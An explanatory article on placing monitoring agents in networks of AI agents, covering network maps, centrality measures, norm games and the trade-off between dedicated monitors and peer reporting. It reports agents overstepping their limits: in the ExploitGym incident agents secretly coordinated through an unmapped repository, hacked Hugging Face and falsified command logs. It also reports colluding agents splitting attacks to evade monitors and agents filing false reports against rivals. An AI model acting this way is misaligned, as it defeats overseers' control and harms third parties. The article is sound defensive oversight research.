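# Where to place monitoring agents in a network of AI agents

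## What monitoring agents do and why their position matters

A monitoring agent is software that watches other software agents and reports their mistakes or rule violations. Developers now build systems in which many AI agents write code together, compete for customers or post on the same platform, and the operator of such a system seldom has the resources to inspect every action. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) gives the example of agents that post content on the web. The system may face fines or lawsuits over posts that break the rules, but checking every post may cost too much. The operator therefore has to choose which agents to watch and where to place the monitors.

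### Agents and the networks they form

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" to mean a system driven by a language model that reasons, plans and acts in repeated cycles. In a multi-agent system, several agents communicate through messages, a shared memory or a coordinating program.

An interaction network maps which agents can affect which others, with agents as nodes and the channels between them as links. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test for drawing a link from one agent to another: the first agent's output enters the text the second reads before producing its own. These links have a direction. A reviewer that reads a programmer's code and never replies depends on the programmer, but the programmer does not depend on it. An agent's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is an agent whose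 degree is far above the network's average.

In a star, every link runs to one central agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a code repository migration along these lines. An orchestrator works out which packages the change affects, sends compatibility checks to worker agents, and combines their findings into an ordered plan. With ten workers that never talk to each other, the orchestrator has degree ten and each worker has degree one.

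In a chain, agents pass work along in a fixed order. One team of coding agents in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) passes work from design to coding to review to testing. Nothing flows back, so an error reaches every later agent but no earlier one.

In a regular network, all agents have the same degree. The mesh in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* is regular because any agent can hand work to any other, so in a team of four, each would have degree three. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) simulates societies on a sparser regular network, a ring in which agents are linked only to their nearest neighbours. News of a violation has to pass through many intermediaries to reach the far side of the ring.

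A scale-free network has a few hubs and many agents with few links. Moltbook, a social platform for language-model agents that opened in January 2026, comes close. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.5 million comments from the platform, covering nearly 40,000 users, and drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post. Agents received comments from 14 others on average, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 1,031. The network fails the statistical test for a scale-free network because the power law that defines the type stops fitting at the high end, but this inequality matters more for placing monitors than the exact curve does.

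### Three roles, three aims

A norm is a rule that agents are supposed to follow and may be penalised for breaking, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Designers can sometimes make a violation impossible, for instance by disabling a command. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) calls this regimentation and contrasts it with enforcement, which means responding to violations after someone detects them. Misleading advertisements are hard to prevent by regimentation because recognising them takes judgement.

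Three roles follow, each with its own aim:

- A monitor observes other agents and reports or flags what it sees. Its aim is to see violations, and the natural measure of success is coverage, the share of agents or links that at least one monitor can observe.
- An enforcer is a monitor that can also impose a sanction. Its aim is to change how agents behave. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes "guardian" agents in older multi-agent systems that could fine or exclude offenders.
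- A corrector repairs errors in other agents' work and punishes nobody.

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that sanctions cannot work without a reliable way to detect violations. Monitoring can happen without enforcement, but even a complete record of violations changes nothing if nobody acts on it.

Monitoring agents can reduce errors a good deal by correcting them, without penalizing any agent. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents worked separately, with no check on their results, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams where a central orchestrator checked results before combining them. The study compared whole architectures, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the checker's position.

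The best position for a monitoring agent can differ between the aims, and a simulated advertising platform helps to show why. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave each of 16 to 64 agents a product to promote. In every round, 64 simulated users voted for the posts they preferred, and the agents then saw the 4, 8 or 16 posts with the most votes. The norms came from Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report one another, and in the simplest version any report removed its target from the platform. Half of the agents ran on models that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, material unrelated to advertising. These agents filed false reports against their competitors, and the platform lost compliant agents nearly as fast as offenders. The platform had many agents watching and severe sanctions, but no step between report and removal at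 which someone judged whether the report was true.

Ye and Steinhardt did not vary where the monitoring agents were placed, but their set-up makes it easy to reason about placement. A monitor meant to detect violations belongs where posts enter the platform. If 64 agents post once each and the monitor reads only a feed of the top 8 posts, it misses 56 of the 64. An enforcer that can handle only a few cases may do better at the top of the feed, because every competitor reads those posts and can learn from them what wins votes.

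As an example of correction, suppose ten of the marketing agents get their product facts from one research agent, which has a figure wrong. A corrector attached to the research agent fixes ten advertisements at once. But there it can't see the false claims that the marketing agents invent themselves, and it has no one to sanction because the research agent made an honest mistake.

### Why agents break norms

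Agents that pursue their own goals have a reason to break a norm whenever breaking it pays. The standard model for two agents is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two marketing agents each choose between an honest advertisement and an exaggerated one, with these payoffs (A's first, then B's):

| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A exaggerates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

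Whatever B does, A earns more by exaggerating, getting 5 instead of 3 if B is honest and 1 instead of 0 if B exaggerates. B faces the same choice, so both exaggerate and earn 1 each, when honesty would have earned them 3 each. In this game, cooperating means being honest and defecting means exaggerating. Game theorists call the four payoffs reward (3), temptation (5), sucker's payoff (0) and punishment (1), which here means only the low payoff when both defect.

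The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Take four agents with 10 units of computing time each. An agent can keep its units or spend them on checking a database that all four use. Every unit spent creates two units of value, which the four share equally. The table gives one agent's payoff:

| Other agents that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This agent contributes** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
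| **This agent keeps its units** | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

An agent gets 5 more in every column by keeping its units. If all four agents reason this way, each ends with 10, half of what it would get if all four cooperated fully. An agent that takes its share of the benefit without contributing is a free rider.

### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod added punishment to a dilemma of this kind, in a simulation that researchers still build on. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt it and set out its rules in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). Twenty agents take turns. An agent can cooperate, which changes nobody's score, or defect, which raises its own score by 3 and lowers each of the other 19 agents' scores by 1. The agent knows the probability S that any given agent will see it defect, and S is redrawn between 0 and 1 for each opportunity. An agent that sees the defection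 may punish it, which lowers the defector's score by 9 and the punisher's by 2.

Each agent's behavior depends on two traits, boldness and vengefulness. An agent defects when its boldness exceeds S, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After every four rounds, the agents with the highest scores leave two copies of themselves and those with the lowest leave none. Small random mutations also alter the traits.

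If all 19 other agents punish every defection they see, a defector expects to score 3 − 171S (19 possible punishers at 9 points each), while every other agent expects −1 − 2S. The defector therefore comes out ahead only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%, so low that hardly anyone would notice the defection.

The weak point is that punishing takes 2 points from the punisher's score. Deterrence benefits the whole population, including agents that leave the punishing to others. This repeats the public-goods game at the level of punishment, and Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, call it the second-order free rider problem. In the simulation, punishers score worse than bystanders and leave fewer copies, so vengefulness declines. Once it is low enough, boldness raises an agent's score. Axelrod had run the game five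 times for 100 generations, with mixed outcomes. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

Axelrod's remedy was the metanorm, a norm that agents must punish those who fail to punish. An agent that sees a defection and lets it pass now risks losing 9 points, and whoever punishes it loses 2. The norm took hold in all five of his runs. Galan and Izquierdo found the same after 100 generations, but over the long run the norm usually collapsed here too. Once defections become rare, almost nobody sees the few that remain, so an agent that fails to punish one is unlikely to be caught. Vengefulness then drifts down until boldness is advantageous again. Raising the temptation from 3 to 10 made the norm more secure because more frequent defections exposed the agents that had stopped punishing. Cutting both the metapunishment and the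 punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth made the norm collapse quickly.

Axelrod also assumed that an agent is equally willing to punish bystanders and defectors. When Sobkowicz separated the two tendencies in a large population where every agent was connected to every other, the willingness to punish bystanders fell to zero. *The evolution of metanorms*, a later replication, broadly supports Axelrod's results but disputes that the two tendencies must be linked, so the question remains open.

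*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) simulates both levels of punishment with eight language-model agents that dine in groups and split the bill. Ordering the expensive meal counts as defection. "Easy-going" agents order the cheap meal and never punish anyone, while "moralists" punish defectors and anyone who fails to punish defectors. Explicit punishment reinforced cooperation. However, the prompts assigned the starting strategies, so the experiment is much better evidence of what happens once punishers exist than of whether agents would punish unasked.

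Metanorms can also lead to a regress, since somebody must then punish the agents that fail to punish the bystanders. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a move away from this regress, towards a designated punisher that acts for the whole group. The operator of a system of AI agents can assign this work to particular agents from the start and pay for it.

### The placement question

Position doesn't matter in Axelrod's game because all agents have the same chance of seeing a given defection. In a network, an agent mostly sees its neighbours, and deterrence depends on how many of them are watching. If each neighbour independently has a 20% chance of noticing a violation, five neighbours catch 67% of violations and twenty catch 99%.

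Placement is an operator's choice of which agents or links to attach its monitors, enforcers or correctors to. Hubs, the agents with the most connections, are the obvious candidates, though the number of connections is only one measure of centrality. A monitor attached to Moltbook's most popular agent could observe comments from 1,031 others, but half of the agents there have heard from six others or fewer, and misconduct among those agents may occur far from any hub.

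Relying on hubs also carries a risk. In a star network, the orchestrator's failure does more damage than the failure of one worker, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes. Sodano and colleagues tested the effect of deleting agents from their map of Moltbook. After they removed 1% of agents at random, the largest connected part kept 99% of its size, but it kept only 75% when they removed the 1% that commented on the most other agents. If oversight runs through the same few agents as the traffic, one failure can disable both. How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters and which agent's output the operator finally uses, as well as on the network's shape, according to *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026). An operator with a limited number of monitors therefore has to choose positions that suit its aim and consider how much of the system would go unwatched, or stop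 working, if one of the chosen agents failed or misbehaved.

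## Mapping which agents affect which

An operator has to map the interaction network before choosing where to place monitoring agents in it, and the same agents can form several networks. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier's agent through a router agent. An audit agent reads the order log, and a forecasting agent writes expected demand to a file that the purchasing agent reads before ordering. The purchasing agent does business with the supplier's agent but never messages it directly. The forecasting agent affects every order without sending any messages.

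### Four maps of the same agents

Each of these relationships belongs on a different map:

| Map | What a link means | A link from the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Transaction map** | Two agents trade or work together | Purchasing and supplier |
| **Message map** | One agent sends messages to another | Purchasing to router |
| **Observation map** | One agent can see what another does | Audit sees purchasing |
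| **Influence map** | One agent changes what another does | Forecasting changes purchasing |

Orders, contracts and task assignments supply the data for the transaction map, but agents that do business with each other can't always see each other's conduct. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) simulate such a society in *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence*. In every round, each agent plays a simple game with a randomly chosen neighbour and learns only its own action and payoff. It then reports both to a supervisor, which collects the reports of its whole group and sends back rules and suggestions. The supervisor therefore knows both moves when the two players belong to its group.

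Yang and colleagues also considered letting supervisors oversee their direct neighbours, but warned that this may not work well in sparse networks. One of their alternatives assigns agents to supervisors at random. Either way, the supervisors depend on what agents report about themselves. An operator that expects some false reports should draw an observation link only where the monitor can see what an agent actually did, for example in a log that the agent can't edit.

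The message map usually starts from a configuration file. According to *MESA* (2026), common frameworks for building agent teams make the operator declare, before the system runs, which agents may exchange messages. But routing decisions during a task determine which of these possible messages contribute to the final output, and some declared links may carry nothing important.

The influence map is the hardest to draw. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish it from an exposure map, which records who has received whose messages, because an agent with limited attention takes in only part of what reaches it. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests whether a link matters by blocking messages from one agent to another and rerunning the task with everything else unchanged. The method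 uses five runs with nothing blocked and five more for each blocked channel. A network with 15 two-way links has 30 channels, so testing them all takes 155 runs for a single task.

That method keeps only the links whose removal makes the result worse, because its purpose is to explain successful teamwork. An operator looking for harmful influence also needs to find links that mainly spread errors, and removing one of those should improve the result. Blocking links one at a time can also miss influence when two agents pass on the same information, because blocking either one may change nothing, although blocking both would.

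*CASPIAN* (2026) estimates influence from records of ordinary operation instead. It counts a sender as influential when knowing the sender's activity improves predictions of the receiver's behavior based on the receiver's own history. This method needs no extra runs but gives weaker evidence, since two agents that react to the same outside event can appear to influence each other.

The operator's aim determines which map matters most. The observation map shows which agents a monitor can cover. The influence map shows where to place a corrector, because an error spreads only where other agents act on it. Placing an enforcer requires both maps, since it must see violations and choose sanctions that will change the behavior of the agents it reaches.

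### Shared files, shared memory and other indirect links

The forecasting agent's file is an indirect link. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. The channel may be a structured call between programs, a message in ordinary language or a file system that several agents read and write. This definition is broader than Xie and colleagues' test, which requires one agent's output to enter the text that another reads. For example, an agent that uses up a shared computing budget affects the others without giving them anything to read.

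Agents can be indirectly linked even where nobody set out to build a multi-agent system. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen any deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. But assistants that work for different employees can affect one another through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

A shared memory can add more links than all the message channels together. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes three memory arrangements. With local memory, each agent keeps a private store, and knowledge passes between agents only in messages. With shared memory, all agents use one store. A hybrid keeps each agent's record of its experiences private but shares the procedures agents have learned. Suppose twelve agents have 15 message links, and the operator then gives them a memory that all of them can read and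 write. All 66 pairs of agents are now linked. The operator can map the memory as a thirteenth node with twelve links instead of drawing 66 lines between agents, which also shows the memory as a place to attach a monitor.

Reid and colleagues call the medium that links depend on, such as a network, a protocol or a shared file system, the substrate. An operator can build a more complete map by starting from these substrates than from the agents' assigned partners. For each substrate, the operator lists which agents can write to it and which can read it, then draws a link from every writer to every reader. *CASPIAN* similarly draws a link wherever one agent can influence another through at least one of four channels (communication, memory, tools and execution). The resulting map shows possible influence, so it will contain more links than the agents use, but for monitoring this is safer than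 missing links.

The map should also mark links that cross the organisation's boundary. The operator controls the links inside it. Contracts or platform terms can govern links to another company's agents, but possibly nothing governs a link to an agent on the open web. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed for human customers gains an outside link as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

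### The message board that OpenAI had not mapped

An incident in July 2026 shows the harm an incomplete map can cause. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant each agent to work alone, so the intended message map had no links. But the agents needed to install software, and OpenAI says it gave models access to an internally hosted package repository for this purpose.

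Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the repository did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could leave a short text where all the others could find it. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used this to ask for help with a task that was impossible to solve as intended. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

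At first, the agents' messages were broadcasts, visible to every agent that found the board. Agents soon started addressing each other by name, and Wijk and colleagues counted about 25,000 messages to particular recipients. When the main listing became unwieldy, some agents set up personal mailboxes and others copied the idea. One agent's mailbox collected 124 entries.

Some agents also became coordinators. On 9 July, one agent sent roughly 20% of all the work assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of the work on, so counting only them would have understated the coordinator's reach. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. By 11 July its share of assignments had fallen to about 5%, as it became less active and other coordinators took over. The investigators consider these shares uncertain because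 they come from automated classification of the messages.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the repository, although they also exchanged some files through outside services. A monitor on the repository could have read nearly all of this traffic. Monitors that checked agents one by one would have had to notice that the agents were answering each other across more than a thousand very long transcripts.

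The link had existed since at least 26 June, when agents were already leaving each other messages in the repository. After an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy on 6 July. This erased the messages but left the link in place, and by 8 July agents were communicating through the new copy.

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed who had communicated with whom by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. Such records can be wrong. The board did not verify senders' names, and one agent accidentally posted under another's. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of commands, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests. A map built from logs is therefore less reliable the more easily agents can alter those logs.

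### Four measures of a central position

Once an operator has a map, centrality measures can rank the positions on it. The examples here and in later sections use a network of twelve agents with 15 two-way links:

- A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, A–F, A–G
- B–C, B–D, B–E, B–F
- G–H
- H–I, H–J, H–K
- K–L

A and B belong to a cluster with C, D, E and F. H is at the centre of a looser group with I, J, K and L. G is the only agent connecting the two groups.

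In the formulas below, n is the number of agents, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if a link runs from agent i to agent j and 0 if not. *MOC* (2026) uses the same notation for teams of language-model agents. *Modeling emergence of norms in multi-agent systems by applying tipping points ideas* (Lopez, 2015) describes degree, betweenness and closeness as standard ways to estimate an agent's influence in a network.

**Degree** counts an agent's links:

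kᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

A has degree 6, B has 5, H has 4, and G and K have 2 each. On a map with one-way links, this formula gives the out-degree, the number of agents that agent i can affect. Adding up aⱼᵢ instead gives the in-degree, the number of agents that can affect agent i. An agent that reads fifty others and writes to none has a high in-degree and an out-degree of zero, so it may be well placed to observe other agents but can't correct them.

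**Betweenness** counts how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between other agents:

bᵢ = Σ σₛₜ(i) / σₛₜ, summed over all pairs of other agents s and t

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σₛₜ(i) is the number that run through i. G has six agents on one side and five on the other, and every path between the two sides runs through it, so its betweenness is 6 × 5 = 30. A also separates five agents from six, which gives it 30 as well. Within A's cluster, C, D, E and F form six pairs, and each pair has two shortest paths, one through A and one through B. A and B each get half a point per pair, which brings A to 33 and gives B a total of 3. H also has 33, and K has 10 because L depends on it to reach the other ten agents.

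**Closeness** measures how near an agent is to all the others:

cᵢ = (n − 1) / Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

The distance dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path from i to j. A reaches six agents in one step, one in two steps, three in three steps and one in four. These distances add up to 21, so A's closeness is 11/21, or 0.52. G has the same total but only a third as many links as A.

**Eigenvector centrality** gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores:

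xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it. It gives every agent a score of 1, replaces each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores, rescales the results, and repeats the last two steps until the scores barely change. The constant λ, about 3.47 here, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. The scores below are scaled so that A's score is 1.

| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Eigenvector |
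|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| C, D, E, F (each) | 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| G | 2 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| H | 4 | 33 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| I, J (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| K | 2 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

B ranks second by degree but has little betweenness because all its neighbours can reach one another through A. G has only two links but carries all the traffic between the groups. H scores high on every measure except eigenvector centrality, where it ranks below C because its neighbours have few links. An operator that picked the three positions with the highest eigenvector scores would choose A, B and one of C to F, leaving H's whole group unmonitored.

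The choice of measure matters less in some networks. Lopez simulated 100 drivers on a network with a few hubs and tested how fast a rule of the road spread from different starting agents. Agents ranked in the top 10% spread it faster than those in the middle or at the bottom, and the pattern was very similar for rankings by degree, betweenness and closeness. However, the simulation compared ranks within each measure and was not designed to single out agents like B and G, which the measures rank differently.

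Eigenvector centrality has a further problem with one-way workflows. In a chain where work only moves forward, λ is zero and the formula breaks down. Liu and colleagues use a relative of it, Katz–Bonacich centrality, which avoids this by giving every agent a small starting score:

πⱼ = (1 − ζ)/n + ζ Σᵢ wᵢⱼ πᵢ

The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's incoming messages that comes from agent j, adjusted for the messages' age and quality. The damping factor ζ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent's score depends on the scores of the agents that read its messages; when ζ is 0, all agents score the same.

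A single missing link can overturn these rankings. Suppose B and H also share a file that the map leaves out. C, D, E and F now have a shorter route to H's group through B, and A has two equally short routes, through B and through G. G's betweenness drops from 30 to 2.5, while B's rises from 3 to 25.5. An operator that put its only monitor at G to watch traffic between the groups would miss most of it. Even on a complete map, betweenness is calculated as if information takes the shortest path and every pair of agents matters equally. An operator can use message logs to check whether traffic runs that way.

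### How often to redraw the map

Some systems need a new map for every task. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several such designs, including DyLAN, which changes the participating agents with each query, and others that generate a new network for each task. Monitors in these systems have to be repositioned when the network changes, or attached to something that stays the same, such as a shared memory.

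In more stable systems, the operator should redraw the map whenever an agent joins or leaves, a message takes a new route, or an agent gains access to a shared medium. Even a small change can make an agent much more central. If K creates three assistants that communicate only with it, its degree rises from 2 to 5 and its betweenness from 10 to 46, close to A and G, which both rise to 48. Language-model agents can create other agents while they work, so this may happen without the operator deciding on it.

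The operator also needs to rebuild the map from logs on a schedule, because redrawing it only after known changes would miss channels like the message board, which nobody at OpenAI had declared. No single interval suits every system, but in that incident the board went from one agent to 53 in three hours, and the leading coordinator lost three quarters of its share of assignments within about two days. A weekly map would have missed both changes. One practical rule is to compare each map with the previous one and shorten the interval if the highest-ranked agents have changed.

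The exposure map in Liu and colleagues' model updates continuously. Each new message strengthens the link from its sender to its recipients, and older messages count for less over time, at a rate the operator has to choose. A faster rate brings new hubs to the top sooner, but it also erases links between agents that rarely communicate, including agents that communicate only when something goes wrong.

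## Choosing between dedicated monitors and peer monitoring

A map of the network shows where monitoring is possible, but the operator still has to decide which agents will do it. The operator can add dedicated monitors that take no part in the work, or let the working agents report one another. The operator can also build checks into each agent and add a system-level layer that inspects what passes between them.

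| Arrangement | What it can see | What it costs | Who can misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dedicated monitors** | All traffic on the channels they watch, including patterns that no single participant sees | Computing time for every message or action they inspect, and a delay if they must approve it first | Whoever controls the monitor, and agents that write text to fool it |
| **Peer reporting** | Whatever the working agents notice about one another | Little until a report arrives, then the cost of checking it | Any agent that gains from a rival's removal |
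| **Built-in checks with a system layer** | Inputs and tool use inside the operator's own agents, and messages between all agents | A check at many steps of the work, and the labour of writing rules for each agent | Whoever writes the rules, and agents that find a channel outside the system layer |

### Dedicated monitors

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes dedicated monitors for systems in which agents from different vendors share one conversation. Each participant sees only part of the conversation, so it may miss a plan that several others carry out together. Asking every vendor to build its own monitoring would also duplicate work and protect some agents better than others. In this design, "sentinel" agents detect problems and a coordinator decides how to respond, for example by quarantining an agent.

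The operator can place a sentinel in three ways, or combine them:

- A **sidecar** runs next to one agent and intercepts its messages. It adds little delay, but the operator needs one for every agent it wants to protect.
- A **proxy** stands where messages enter or leave the shared space. It can block any message, but it slows traffic down and its failure can stop the traffic altogether.
- A **continuous listener** receives a copy of every message. It has the widest view and delays nothing, but it can only raise an alarm after delivery.

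Gosmar and Dahl tested a continuous listener on 1,000 test messages written by a language model, half of them attacks. When it used Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, to inspect the messages, the listener caught 419 of the 500 attacks and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. It caught every attempt to extract confidential data but only 68 of the 100 messages that contained or invited false claims. Four fixed text patterns caught 130 attacks and wrongly flagged 50 harmless messages.

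Most operators should expect far fewer attacks than this. If attacks made up 1% of 10,000 messages, the same error rates would produce about 84 correct alarms and 1,129 false ones, so over 90% of alarms would be false. A listener with these error rates can flag messages for closer inspection, but it shouldn't be able to remove agents by itself.

Gemma also took an average of 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop. At that speed, it would take more than a week to check 70,000 messages, which is about the number of messages and files the agents exchanged in the OpenAI incident. The text patterns took less than a tenth of a millisecond per message. Gosmar and Dahl therefore used the two most precise patterns to flag messages without Gemma, and sent everything else to Gemma. This caught as many attacks as Gemma alone, with no more false alarms, but Gemma still had to check 911 of the 1,000 messages.

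An operator also has to set the alarm threshold for its model. At the default settings, another small model, Qwen3 8B, caught 40% of the attacks in one half of the test messages. Gosmar and Dahl then used the other half to choose lower thresholds. With these, Qwen3 caught 69% of the attacks in the first half, while its false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1% of harmless messages.

Their tests did not cover collusion, in which agents secretly work together against the rest of the system. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested it with two kinds of dedicated monitor. One judges each action by itself, while the other, called a guardian, also keeps a history. In their main test, several coding agents worked on different faults in the same software, and the attack came either from one compromised agent or from a colluding pair. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

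| | One compromised agent | Colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 72% | 30% |
| **Monitor that judges single actions** | 12% | 30% |
| **Guardian that keeps a history** | 12% | 34% |

Both monitors stopped most attacks by a single agent, but neither had a measurable effect on collusion. The difference between 30% and 34% is well within the margin of error. Hagag and colleagues explain that colluding agents can divide an attack into actions that each look harmless. For example, one agent might add a way to skip the password check during testing, and another might later connect it to the public login page. The guardian's history did not solve this problem. The experiment leaves open whether a monitor designed to compare the agents' work side by side would do better.

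The attackers followed fixed scripts, so an attacker that adapts to the monitor would probably succeed more often than 12% of the time. The monitor that judged single actions also blocked at least one legitimate action in 28% of harmless tasks. Agents recovered by trying again, and their success on these tasks did not measurably change. When Hagag and colleagues raised the alarm threshold enough to stop the false blocks, the compromised agent's success rate rose back to 30%. An operator can accept more false alarms from a monitor that blocks single actions than from one that removes agents, because an agent can retry a blocked action.

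Dedicated monitors also need enough coverage. Tamang and Bora (2025), in *Enforcement Agents*, simulated six drones guarding the centre of a map, one of which ignored intruders. An enforcer that noticed a drone failing to react to a nearby intruder could switch it back to normal behaviour. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times with each number of enforcers:

| Enforcers | Runs in which an enforcer corrected the faulty drone | Runs in which the drones held the centre |
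|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| **1** | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| **2** | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

These counts come from the run-by-run log, which doesn't match the 7.4% success rate for one enforcer in the paper's summary. Tamang and Bora attribute many of the failures to the enforcers' limited range, and the simulation's detection radius covers only about 2% of the map. With two enforcers, the drones still lost the centre in 11 of the 19 runs in which an enforcer corrected the faulty drone. The corrections may have come too late, or even six well-behaved drones may have been too few. The study has no runs without a faulty drone, so it can't separate these explanations.

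### Working agents that report one another

Peer reporting saves the operator from inspecting everything, because working agents already see some of what the others do. Ye and Steinhardt tested it in three environments. The first was the advertising platform described earlier. In the second, pairs of chatbot services answered the same request and simulated users voted for the better answer. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose stock could collapse if they caught too much. In all three, half of the agents were bad, and any report removed the agent it named. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds.

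The fine-tuned agents broke the norms more often than good agents did in all three environments. Their false reports did the same damage among the chatbots as on the advertising platform, and the system removed good chatbots nearly as fast as bad ones. But in the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate.

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what the agents stood to gain. An advertising agent benefits when any competitor is removed, even one that has broken no rules. In the fishery, agents that overfish threaten everyone's catch, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report them. An operator considering peer reporting should therefore ask whether its agents would gain if an innocent one were removed.

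This test doesn't cover agents that report without calculating their interests. The researchers also created bad agents by instructing them to win at all costs. In the fishery, these agents made so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds. The fine-tuned agents made false reports at about the same rate whether the advertising platform had 16, 32 or 64 agents, so an operator can't count on smaller groups to prevent abuse.

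### Reliability scores and escalating penalties

One fix is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model, the verifier, read the reported agent's recent actions and remove the agent only if it found a clear violation. But every report then requires a check, and an agent whose false report is rejected can file another in the next round. Removing agents that make false reports stops this, but it punishes an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse.

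Their solution gives each agent a reliability score, which starts at 2/3 and changes with the accuracy of its reports:

1. When one agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the reported agent.
2. Once the total reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the reported agent. One report from a new agent is enough, while agents with low scores need others to report the same target.
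3. If the verifier finds a violation, the system removes the target and raises the scores of the agents that reported it. If it finds none, their scores fall. The suspicion total then returns to zero.

In the simplest version, true and false reports carry equal weight. If v is the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed and f the number it has rejected, the agent's score is:

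ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. Two true reports make up for each false one, so up to a third of its reports can be false without its score ending up below 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report cost more than the one before:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

| False reports so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
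| **Score with equal weights** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| **Score with escalating penalties** | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| **True reports needed to return to 0.67 after escalating penalties** | 0 | 6 | 18 | 36 |

The first two rows assume that the agent has made no true reports. Under equal weights, an agent could make 100 false reports out of 300 and keep its score at 2/3 or above. With escalating penalties, it could make only 9. A false report never removes the agent that made it, so an honest agent can recover from a mistake.

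Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by their true-removal rate (the share of violators removed) and false-removal rate (the share of compliant agents removed). At the same true-removal rate, their best rule had half the false-removal rate of a rule that removes an agent after any report. The table summarises both rates over the whole simulation for the fine-tuned agents. Random removal would give a value of 1, and a value of 2 means roughly that violators were twice as likely to be removed as compliant agents.

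| Rule | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove on any report** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **Check reports first** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| **Check reports and remove false reporters** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **Reliability score, equal weights** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| **Reliability score, escalating penalties** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

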